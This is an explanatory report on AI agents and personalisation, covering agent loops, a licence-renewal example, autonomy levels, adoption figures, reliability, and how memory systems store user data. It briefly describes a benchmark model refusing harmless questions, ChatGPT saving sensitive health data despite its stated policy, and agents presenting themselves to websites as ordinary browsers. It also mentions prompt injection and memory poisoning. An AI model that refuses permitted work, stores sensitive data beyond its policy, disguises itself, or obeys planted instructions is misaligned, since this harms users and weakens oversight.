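# Agentic and Personalised AI: How Systems That Act for People and Use Their Private Data Change Safety and Oversight

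## What is an AI agent, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each action to choose the next. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model but only replies to messages, leaving any action to the user. Agents for general use are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents, 24 of which came out or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. Many agents also draw on their users' private data, such as mail, calendars and earlier conversations, so one system may hold a great deal of information about a person and also act in that person's name.

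### From text to action

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it assigns sensible probabilities to the fragments that might come next in a given text. To produce a reply, software repeatedly runs the model, picks a likely fragment and adds it to the text. Further training steers the continuations towards useful answers. The model's output is still only text, which a chatbot displays on a screen.

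A driver in Great Britain whose photocard licence is about to expire might ask a chatbot to renew it. (The example is adapted from *AI Agents and Memory*, a briefing by the think tank New America, which uses an American licence.) The chatbot replies with instructions, which the driver must then carry out. If they are right, they match the government's page *Renew your driving licence*: sign in, prove your identity, pay £14, wait about a week for the card, then post the old one to the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA). A good answer also lists what the driver needs, which according to DVLA's *How to renew your driving licence online* (2022) is a passport, the current licence and the addresses of the last three years.

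An agent wraps the model in ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, date the current wave to 2023, when small open-source projects such as AutoGPT first did this. Those early agents mostly got stuck. They did establish that the gap between writing text and taking actions was smaller than people had assumed. The scaffolding runs a loop:

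1. The user states a goal, here "renew my driving licence". The scaffolding passes it to the model along with a description of each available tool: a web browser, a mailbox, a calendar.
2. The model writes its choice of action as a tool call, a request in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. For a browser this might be "open page" and an address.
3. The scaffolding checks the request against the user's permissions (standing rules about what the agent may read or do) and carries it out.
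4. The result goes back to the model as more text or as an image: the contents of the page, say, or an error message.
5. The model runs again on the longer record and writes the next tool call. If the page shows that nobody can renew online after a change of name, and the mailbox shows that the driver married last year, the sensible next choice is to stop and report.
6. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer in place of a tool call, when only the user can supply what is missing, or when the run hits a limit on time, steps or money.

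An agent doesn't need a more capable model than a chatbot does. Osmond and Jego (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of official definitions, that even the most advanced model has no agency while it only generates text, whereas a small, older model has a lot if it runs in a loop with permission to change a database.

### Through an interface or through the screen

Tool calls reach outside services in two ways. The first is through the service's programming interface, or API, a set of requests that the service publishes for other software to use. A connector uses an API to link an agent to an outside account, such as a mailbox. Most connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that Anthropic developed and 20 of the 30 agents in the Index support. In the second, the agent opens the website that people use, receives the page as text or as a picture, and issues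 clicks and keystrokes.

HMRC (2026), the British tax authority, lets software use its API, but the terms of its online services forbid software from signing in and imitating a person in the browser, even just to read. With the API, the customer signs in with HMRC directly and consents, and the software gets an access token without ever receiving the password. The ban covers tax accounts, not driving licences, and HMRC has promised clearer rules on automation. When an agent uses an API, the service's operator decides which requests are possible and knows that software is making them. An agent that uses the screen needs no cooperation from the operator, so it can work almost anywhere, and it can use any button the customer could.

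The service may also not know that it is dealing with an agent. Loosemore (2026) writes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services, that some agents identify themselves with a digital signature, while others work inside the customer's ordinary browser session and may be impossible to tell from the customer. Among the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found one that signs its web requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and six that explicitly present themselves to websites as a normal Chrome browser.

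### The licence renewal, step by step

Drivers can renew a driving licence with DVLA online, at a Post Office or by post. An agent would use the website, and connectors to access the driver's own records. A run might go as follows.

| Step | The agent reads | The agent sends or pays | What may remain in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the service | Search results, the official page | A search query | The text of every page it opened |
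| Gather details | Old emails and files, for past addresses and a passport scan | Search requests to the mailbox and file store | Addresses, passport number, any other mail that came up |
| Sign in | The sign-in page | Nothing, if the driver enters the password and security code | A session that keeps the account open |
| Fill in the form | The driver's details on the account | Passport number, licence number, three years of addresses | Copies or screenshots of the form |
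| Pay | The payment page | £14 and the card details | The card details, if the driver saved them |
| Finish | The confirmation email | A summary to the driver, a calendar reminder to post the old card back | A note for later sessions that the licence is new |

An agent ought to hand over to the driver at the sign-in step. DVLA may send drivers to GOV.UK One Login, the government's identity service, according to DVLA's *Terms and conditions*. In *Help someone use GOV.UK One Login*, the government tells friends and relatives never to enter someone's password or security codes for them, or answer the identity questions. The guidance addresses human helpers, but it would be odd to let software do what friends and relatives should not.

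### What changes when software acts

A chatbot that gets the fee wrong does no harm until the driver acts on the mistake. Staufer and colleagues distinguish chatbots from agents on this basis: chatbots often cause harm through the people who use their output, while agents can cause it directly. Once the agent submits the form, DVLA has an application on file, whether or not the driver checks the agent's work. An agent can also affect people and organisations outside the conversation. The driver is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. DVLA and the former landlord whose emails came up in the search for an old address are third parties, meaning that the agent affects them but they are neither its principal nor its provider. Using the word "principal" does not by itself make the software a legal agent. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the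 Internet Ecosystem*, warn against confusing software agents with legal agents, who can bind a principal to a contract.

Some of the agent's actions cannot be undone. A new licence runs from the day DVLA approves it, not from the old one's expiry date, so if the agent renews eight months early, the driver loses those eight months. The driver may get a mistaken payment refunded, but no one can retrieve a passport number sent to the wrong website. In New America's version of the errand, the agent also applies for a disability placard but submits an outdated medical record, and the user loses the benefit without learning why.

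An agent that starts from a web search may well open the wrong website. DVLA warns drivers about third-party renewal sites, which often charge a premium for passing on an application. A chatbot with no web access works from what its user typed, while an agent reads the pages and emails it finds during a task, which anyone could have written. Those pages and emails may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

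An agent also takes more steps than a chatbot before the user checks its work. In a conversation, the user reads each answer before anything follows from it. Renewing a licence might take twenty tool calls, during which the driver is probably doing something else. Some products also make it hard to step in. Staufer and colleagues found that once a user has given Perplexity's Comet browser a task, there is no easy way to steer it until it finishes. Toner and colleagues observe that a chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task. If each step succeeds 98 times in 100, independently of the others, all twenty succeed with probability 0.98²⁰, or about two times in three. This estimate is somewhat too low, because the agent receives error messages and can try again. But nothing prompts it to correct a mistake that triggers no error message, such as entering an old address in the right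 box.

The agent does all this under the driver's name, with access to much more than the errand requires. Since March 2026, drivers have been able to report medical conditions through their DVLA account, according to *Driving and vehicle services*, a page of the government's digital roadmap. One Login already opens a range of government services and will eventually replace all other ways of signing in on GOV.UK, according to the government's *Using your GOV.UK One Login*. An agent that could use that login freely would be able to reach all of those services, even though it only needs to spend £14.

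Oversight is the ability of people to know what a system does, to judge it, and to stop or correct it. Using a chatbot already involves much of this, since nothing happens until somebody has read the answer. With an agent, somebody has to build in oversight by providing a record of the run, a way to stop it, and an approval request before a payment. An approval request is a pause in which the agent asks a person to allow one particular action. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of their 30 agents. They found none for four agents that carry out tasks autonomously.

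### The dispute over definitions

People who study agents don't agree on what counts as one. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper from February 2026, compares definitions. In *Agentic AI*, an analysis for the French data protection authority CNIL, Darous (2026) counts about ten definitions in the OECD paper. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data. The usual definitions therefore give little guidance on the private information that an agent like the driver's would use.

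Sources disagree about what "agentic" means. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's summary of the working paper, describes AI agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", and reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over longer periods. The European Data Protection Supervisor makes a similar distinction, but CIANum, a French advisory council, does not. Osmond and Jego think the distinction is a mistake, and the licence example supports them. A single agent with a browser and a mailbox can do everything in the table above, but a rule written for "agentic AI" in the narrow sense would not cover it.

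Companies also define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that fills in a renewal form arguably meets OpenAI's definition, because it completes a task for the user, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's, because a programmer settled every step in advance. Darous reads the European Commission's definition as broad enough to include robot vacuum cleaners, but finds that most of the official definitions were written with language models in mind, even where they don't mention them.

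Toner and colleagues decline to draw a single line. They name four characteristics, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- goal complexity, from one explicit task to long-term or varied aims;
- environment complexity, from simple and predictable settings to open-ended ones;
- independent planning and adaptation, from following set steps to working out a route and changing it;
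- direct action, from advising a person to acting without one.

The chatbot that explains how to renew a licence scores near zero on the last of these. A version that fills in the form but leaves the driver to press "submit" scores higher, and one that also submits the form scores higher still. An agent that tracks the expiry dates of all the driver's documents and renews each in time also scores higher on goals and planning. This sequence has no natural point at which a non-agent becomes an agent, which is the argument for treating agency as a matter of degree.

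Osmond and Jego also reject the idea that autonomy is a "slider". They argue that a system either produces one output and halts or runs in a loop with tools, and that the loop is a different structure. They are right that the loop is a real threshold and that the risk depends heavily on what engineers connect to it. But systems that run in a loop still differ enormously, even though one connected to a pocket calculator has the same structure as one connected to a bank account. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. People who need a practical cut-off can still choose one. Staufer and colleagues admitted a product to the Index only if, among other things, it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and could change things on a computer as well as read them.

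### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving. Engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. In the table below, the placements of Microsoft Copilot and Operator come from that paper, and the others come from Staufer and colleagues, who used public documentation up to the end of 2025.

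| Level | User's role | The licence renewal at this level | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The driver works through the website and asks for help with a question or a field | Microsoft Copilot; ordinary chat in ChatGPT |
| 2 | Collaborator | Driver and agent divide the steps, and the driver can take over at any moment | OpenAI's Operator; ChatGPT Agent (levels 2 to 4) |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks which address is current and whether to renew now or wait | "Deep research" modes of chat products (levels 3 to 5) |
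| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything except the sign-in, and asks for a yes before paying | Perplexity's Comet (levels 4 to 5) |
| 5 | Observer | The agent renews the licence unprompted; the driver can read a log or switch the agent off | HubSpot's Breeze business agents, when an event triggers them |

In Britain, the One Login rules would limit this errand to level 4 or below, since a person has to sign in. Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov service goes further, handling licence renewals and other recurring needs "without users having to ask", according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (DGE). That description would put it at or near level 5. The government runs the system itself, so no outside software has to impersonate the citizen.

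Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. The same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels, depending on when its developers make it stop and ask. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The reverse is true of an agent that can open the driver's mailbox and bank account but checks before every step. The level is therefore a poor guide to danger unless one also knows what the agent can access. Feng and colleagues also note that neighbouring levels can carry similar risks, as when a level 4 agent needs only one click to do what a level 5 agent does alone.

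The level of autonomy can also vary within a single product. ChatGPT can do anything from answering a question to acting autonomously on the web, and Staufer and colleagues worry that users won't foresee which requests will have real consequences. Lassiter and Bent cite some evidence for this from a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go. The researchers called this "prompt gambling".

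### Why personal data comes with it

Personalisation means adapting a system's behaviour to one person using data about them. It can happen without agency, as when a chatbot keeps a user's preferred language in its memory (information that a system keeps about a user and uses again in later sessions). Agency is harder to achieve without personal data. The driver's agent can't fill in the form without three years of addresses, and if it has to ask for them every time, it saves the driver little effort. New America counts memory, login credentials and a lasting user profile among an agent's components. Acting for a user also gives an agent more personal data. Each connector that lets it act on an account usually lets it read that account, and each completed task leaves details that would make the next one quicker. Darous expects the combination of connected accounts, stored histories and persistent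 memory to make highly personalised profiles easier to build. Developers also want this data because an agent that fits one user closely is a better product, and Toner and colleagues warned in 2024 that demand for it would worsen existing privacy problems.

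## How widely are agents used, and how reliably do they work?

Technology companies promote agents as the next step after chatbots. Meta launched one for the general public in September 2026. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) asked whether people would use it. Millions have installed it, but it is harder to find out how much work people give such agents and how often the agents get it right.

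### From browser agents to always-on agents

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025 to American subscribers paying $200 a month. Perplexity's Comet browser and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent followed in July. These agents typically worked on a task the user set and then stopped. The personal agents that arrived in the second half of 2026 are always on, even after the user closes the app. Each has a computer in the cloud and can take on a standing job such as looking after the family calendar. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, traces the idea of such agents to the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who in 1994 described agents as personal assistants that learn from their users.

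Three large companies launched such agents within eight weeks. The table draws mainly on the companies' own announcements (SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), Meta's *Introducing Muse* and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*) and on Forlini's *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026).

| | Grok Bot | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and launch | SpaceXAI, 11 August 2026 (beta) | Meta, 8 September 2026 | OpenAI, 29 September 2026 |
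| What it offers | "Teammates" that sign in to work tools and do jobs such as sales outreach and bug fixes | Errands and longer projects: email, travel, shopping, getting a bill lowered | Standing tasks at home and at work: following a project, catching a price rise, starting a refund request |
| How users reach it | Desktop and iPhone app | Its own app, the web, WhatsApp | ChatGPT, text message, Slack, Microsoft Teams |
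| Who can use it | Subscribers; large business customers since September | Adults in the United States at launch | Pro and Business Premium subscribers at launch; Plus subscribers worldwide since 2 December |
| Price | Comes with paid SuperGrok and Cursor plans | Free for most needs, with paid plans for heavier use | For individuals, from $100 a month at launch and $20 since December |

All three stop for approval before certain actions. Grok Bot is mainly for work, and GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026) lists the access and audit controls that SpaceXAI added for large companies. OpenAI has lowered its entry price fastest. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026), a dot on a personal account required ChatGPT Pro until OpenAI extended dots to the $20 plan nine weeks after launch. The same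 release brought dots to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI had left these places out at first, and Forlini suggested that their strict privacy laws might be the reason.

### Downloads and delegated work

People downloaded Muse more than 10 million times between its launch and mid-November, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), which makes it one of the fastest-growing apps on record. It was still top of Apple's App Store after six weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, takes that as a sign that personal agents are not a fad, but he also thinks most people have no idea what to do with them. Muse's downloads equal about 1% of the more than a billion people who use Google's AI tools each month, a figure Nordqvist (2026) gives in *What Google's new AI study tells us*. Downloads also don't measure use,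 since people who installed the app may have connected no accounts or tried it only once.

Figures from workplaces have a similar weakness. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work*, cites a security company's monitoring data showing that Muse had touched corporate data at 39% of companies within six weeks of its launch, and dots at 18% within two weeks. Lorica adds that employees aren't waiting for their IT departments to approve. But one employee using an agent with a work mailbox is presumably enough for a company to be counted, and security companies have an interest in making the problem look large. The figures are good evidence that people bring personal agents from home to the office, but they don't measure how much office work the agents do.

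The best evidence on delegated work comes from software. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed the use of Codex, an OpenAI agent that began as a programming tool in April 2025 and now also does other computer work. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers didn't read them. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

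These records show people giving an agent work to do, so they are much more informative than download counts. But OpenAI employs or pays most of the researchers, the eight-hour figure is an estimate, and a request for a long task doesn't mean the agent completed it. Nearly everyone inside OpenAI uses Codex, which has largely replaced ChatGPT for business purposes there. Staff have no usage limits and plenty of colleagues to learn from, so it is unclear whether other people will come to use agents the same way. Johnston and colleagues found a similar but smaller and more uneven shift outside the company, particularly within organisations. Older ways of using AI are also still growing. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) found that ChatGPT Enterprise grew rapidly up to March 2026, with workers using it for writing, technical work, communication and pulling information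 together.

Evidence from outside OpenAI also suggests that people use agents largely for computer work. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, found that people use agents in many fields but use tools for taking action mainly in computer-based tasks and occupations. It also cites research on Perplexity's Comet, an agent used mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations.

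The public evidence on errands is much thinner and mostly anecdotal. In *How I'm Using AI Agents*, Caplan (2026) describes a week when the agents he was testing booked his train tickets, briefed him on overnight email and found an important contract he had overlooked. Lorica has friends whose agents order groceries and negotiate bills. These accounts show that agents can do such things for enthusiasts, but not how many of Muse's 10 million downloads led to a completed errand or how many errands went wrong.

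### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to estimate each model's chance of success at each task length. The length at which that chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. Task length is the time a person takes, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task far sooner.

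*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and horizons are currently doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 50% chance is a low bar for somebody who wants a job done. The usual curve has the form

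p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and h is 27 hours. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a little under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Real values of b differ between models, so this is an illustration, but the drop is large for any plausible value.

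The curve is also least trustworthy at the short end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Uncertainty in the human timings also makes any single figure much less secure than the steep upward trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the timings as large as the normal spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so 27 hours could be 12 or 62.

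It is unclear how far this trend applies to errands. METR's tasks largely involve software, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of attempts. Some of METR's tasks call for judgement, and models are improving on those too, but they remain weaker there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. For errands, it is easy to check whether an agent bought a ticket for the right train, but much harder to check whether it got the best available deal on broadband.

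### Right once and right every time

A user who delegates a weekly task needs the agent to get it right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency on very simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, giving 16 correct answers out of 16.

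The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure of consistency, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Models that differed slightly on single tries differed much more on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on consistency, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions.

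Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had tripped up at least one model, so models should do better on everyday requests. People working without tools got 91% of the groups' starting questions right. The benchmark uses single questions rather than agent tasks, but some findings are still relevant to agents. Visual errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped little with them. Agents that work from screenshots of web pages depend on the same kind of perception, though the benchmark's images are mostly AI-generated scenes. Kelly and colleagues also cite Rabanser and others (2026), who found that agents' consistency from run to run has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

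### How errors add up, and how agents repair them

The licence renewal took about twenty steps, and longer tasks have more steps that can fail. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, all the steps in a 50-step task succeed only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

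Reducing the error rate per step by a factor of ten makes an agent fairly reliable on a 50-step task that it would otherwise often fail. This is one reason agents could go from mostly getting stuck in 2023 to being useful in 2026 without any sudden improvement in the underlying models.

These figures treat failures as independent, but Kelly and colleagues' results show that this assumption can be far off. At 97% accuracy per answer, 16 independent answers would all be right about 61% of the time. The best models got all 16 right 86% of the time because their mistakes cluster. They get some questions wrong nearly every time and most others right nearly every time. An agent with errors like these will do better over many routine steps than the table suggests, but it will also tend to repeat a mistake when it tries again.

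An agent's ability to fix its own mistakes makes a bigger difference. Besides responding to error messages, it can reopen a form to check what it typed, or notice that the confirmation shows the wrong date. If an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps catches and fixes 90% of those mistakes, its failure rate per step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%.

That calculation assumes the agent can undo its mistakes. If two of the 50 steps are irreversible, such as sending an email and buying a non-refundable ticket, the agent can repair mistakes only on the other 48, and success falls to 0.999⁴⁸ × 0.99², or about 93%. The fall is small, but nearly a third of the remaining failures now come from those two steps. Even if the agent caught every other mistake, its success rate would be only about 98%. Failures on the two steps are also more serious because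 nobody can undo them. Any check on such a step, by the agent or a person, has to come before the agent acts.

Software suits agents well because a programmer's agent can run tests to check whether its code works and restore the previous version if it doesn't. Johnston and colleagues also describe software results as comparatively easy to verify. An agent that cancels an insurance policy can't test its work this way or undo the cancellation by restoring an earlier version.

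### Where agents are already the next stage

For software, the companies' claim is already true. People are delegating more long programming tasks, and the models are good enough to justify this as long as a person or a program tests the result. Office work is moving the same way, quickly in some organisations and hardly at all in others. Lorica predicts that knowledge workers will widely use personal agents in 2027, which seems plausible for repetitive tasks with a clear right answer, such as finding overdue invoices.

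Companies sell agents for personal errands, but it has yet to be shown that people widely use them that way. The evidence that agents are reliable enough is strongest for errands where a mistake does little harm or the user sees the result before it matters, such as watching for a price drop, sorting email, drafting a reply or filling a basket. It is much weaker for paying, sending and cancelling without a check. If an agent got one in a hundred of these errands wrong, a user who delegated one a day would see an error every few months, and 10 million such users would see 100,000 errors a day.

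## How does an AI system become personalised?

An agent that knows too little about its user can complete every step of an errand and still get a poor result, such as booking a steakhouse for a vegetarian. Personalisation can supply the missing information in five ways. The user can write instructions. The system can save facts from conversations or search the conversations themselves. A connector can give the system access to the user's mail and files. A developer can also train the model further on the user's data. Only further training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. The other four add material to the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it starts writing.

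### What users gain

The most obvious effect of memory is that users repeat themselves less. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system for ChatGPT in June 2026, includes two answers to a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT listed types of equipment and left the user to work out which were compatible. With memory, it already had details of the user's camera, housing and two makes of flash. It named a trigger that fits one make and warned that probably no single trigger would work with both.

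An assistant can also find things the user never thought to tell it. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a vice-president at Google, describes queuing at a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's tyre size or number plate. He asked Gemini, Google's assistant, which found the size, suggested all-weather tyres because his photos showed family road trips, and read the plate number off another photo.

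These are companies' own showcase examples, and neither user was badly off without the help. Personalisation could matter more to people whom a generic system serves badly. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report, notes that patients repeatedly have to restate their symptoms, medications and allergies, often while ill. It also describes a hypothetical pupil whose profile moves with her between learning programs. The profile records that she needs large text and high contrast, learns best from worked examples, and has about half an hour on weekdays. Without it, she would have to ask for these adjustments each time, and some of the people who most need them are the least able to ask. But evidence that memory improves learning or health is still scarce.

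### Instructions the user writes

In the simplest method, the user types something like "Use plain English and avoid tables, because I use a screen reader" into a settings page. Software copies the text into the prompt of each new conversation. OpenAI calls this text "custom instructions". The user can read and edit every word, and a change takes effect in the next conversation.

The user writes the instructions, so the system doesn't have to infer them, but they go out of date if the user forgets to change them. Their main weakness is that people have to know what to write and bother to write it. Stanford HAI argues that systems which depend on such deliberate effort impose a "usability tax" and don't scale.

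### The life of a saved memory

Saved memory removes that effort. Suppose a user asks for quick dinner ideas in April and mentions that her vegan daughter is staying until June. That remark can affect a later request in four steps.

1. **Extraction.** While answering, the model picks out something that might be useful later and writes a tool call containing a short note. In the version of ChatGPT that Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the tool had the name "bio". A good note would be "User's vegan daughter is staying until June". A bad one would be "User is vegan".
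2. **Storage.** Ordinary software saves the note outside the model, ideally with a date. Many systems also save an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning, so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists.
3. **Retrieval.** In September the user asks her agent to book a restaurant. Software computes an embedding for the request and compares it with the embedding of each note, typically by the formula (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where a and b are the two lists. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The software selects the few notes with the highest scores. If there are only a few notes in total, it can skip the search and use them all.
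4. **Insertion.** The software adds the selected notes to the prompt along with the request. The model's weights are the same as before, but it now has the word "vegan" in front of it and searches for vegan restaurants. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, ChatGPT may use dietary preferences in this way to refine a restaurant search.

Wrong inferences usually arise during extraction. Dash and colleagues found that one participant's request for "bands like Nirvana" had become the note "User likes Nirvana", which would be wrong if the request was for a friend's playlist. Stored facts can also go out of date. Even the good note about the daughter is misleading after June unless the model compares it with today's date.

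Retrieval can return notes that resemble a request but aren't relevant to it, and it can miss relevant notes that use different words. Dash and colleagues found signs that existing memories influence new ones, so mistakes can also spread. In an attack called memory poisoning, someone plants a false note in storage, which can affect every later conversation that retrieves it.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

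Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe or the United States. They used their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to obtain their chat histories, which they donated to the researchers. Sixty-five of the users had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in total, an average of about 32 each.

Only 84 of those entries (4%) followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT initiated the other 96%. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". They will have missed some that users worded differently, but ChatGPT would still have initiated most of the entries unless they missed a great many.

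OpenAI's model GPT-4o then labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Of the 65 people, 35 had at least one entry with specially protected data, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. Just over half the entries recorded something about a person's state of mind, usually a wish or a goal, but in one case a fear of failure in career decisions.

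The labels are rough. On a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers only 73% of the time about whether an entry contained personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably includes everything saved in someone's account. The 28% is therefore better understood as the share of entries that contain an obviously personal detail, such as a name.

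Most of the entries were accurate. GPT-4o rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The weakly supported and unsupported entries come to about three per person, though some of them may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see the files that participants had uploaded. The paper's headline accuracy figure of 84% comes from a weaker test, the average share of an entry's words that appear somewhere in the user's own text.

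Every participant had held at least 100 conversations, so lighter users probably have fewer entries. The study covers ChatGPT's older system of separate notes, which OpenAI has since largely replaced.

### Learning what to remember

In, Kim and colleagues argue in *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) that the information worth saving differs from person to person. An assistant needs to remember conversations about travel for somebody who spends months planning a honeymoon, but not for somebody who once asked about flights. Most memory systems apply the same rules to both people.

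To test whether a system could learn the difference, the researchers built PerMem-Bench, a benchmark with 20 invented users whose conversations span 15 to 20 months. Language models wrote the users' habits, life events and conversations. Some conversations belong to long projects and contain facts the system should keep, on average 53 per user. Others are one-off questions. A second version runs for up to 32 months, and the users' habits change partway through.

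The researchers limited three existing memory systems to 200 entries each. After each conversation, a language model judged whether it belonged to a long project. If it didn't, the system saved nothing from it.

When the researchers supplied the right answer for every conversation, the memory systems kept substantially more of the important facts and answered more questions correctly from them. The gains were largest when storage was tightest. When a model had to make the judgement, most of the benefit disappeared:

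- Gates that looked at each conversation alone, or with summaries of a few recent ones, did worse than no gate at all.
- A gate that kept running notes on each user's projects did best, but it improved the results only slightly. In one version it missed under 2% of the conversations worth saving but also let through 65% of the one-off ones, so it hardly filtered anything.
- When a user finished a project, the gate with running notes went on treating new questions about the same subject as part of it.

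The experiment shows that a system can gain a lot by ignoring the right things, and that current methods are bad at identifying them. How much real products would gain is less certain, because real people's interests don't divide neatly into projects and one-off questions, and a limit of 200 entries is tight. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from past chats, although a prompt still has limited room. In and colleagues also suggest asking users to approve entries before the system saves them. This would avoid the prediction problem but require some of the effort that memory is meant to save.

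### Searching past conversations

A system that saves notes has to select immediately what will matter later. A system can postpone that choice by keeping whole transcripts and searching them when a new request arrives. Software compares the request with passages from old conversations, as it does with saved notes, and inserts the closest matches into the prompt. The words "until June" are kept because no model has summarised the conversation. But the search may find an old remark and miss the later one that corrected it.

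ChatGPT combines this approach with summarising. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024, and a year later added a background process called "dreaming" that goes through past chats and compiles what seems useful. OpenAI built the June 2026 version, which keeps a broader summary current, partly because saved notes became outdated. In the company's example of this problem, a user at home in California asks for a late takeaway, and ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore because of a remark the user made on a trip. Dreaming is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

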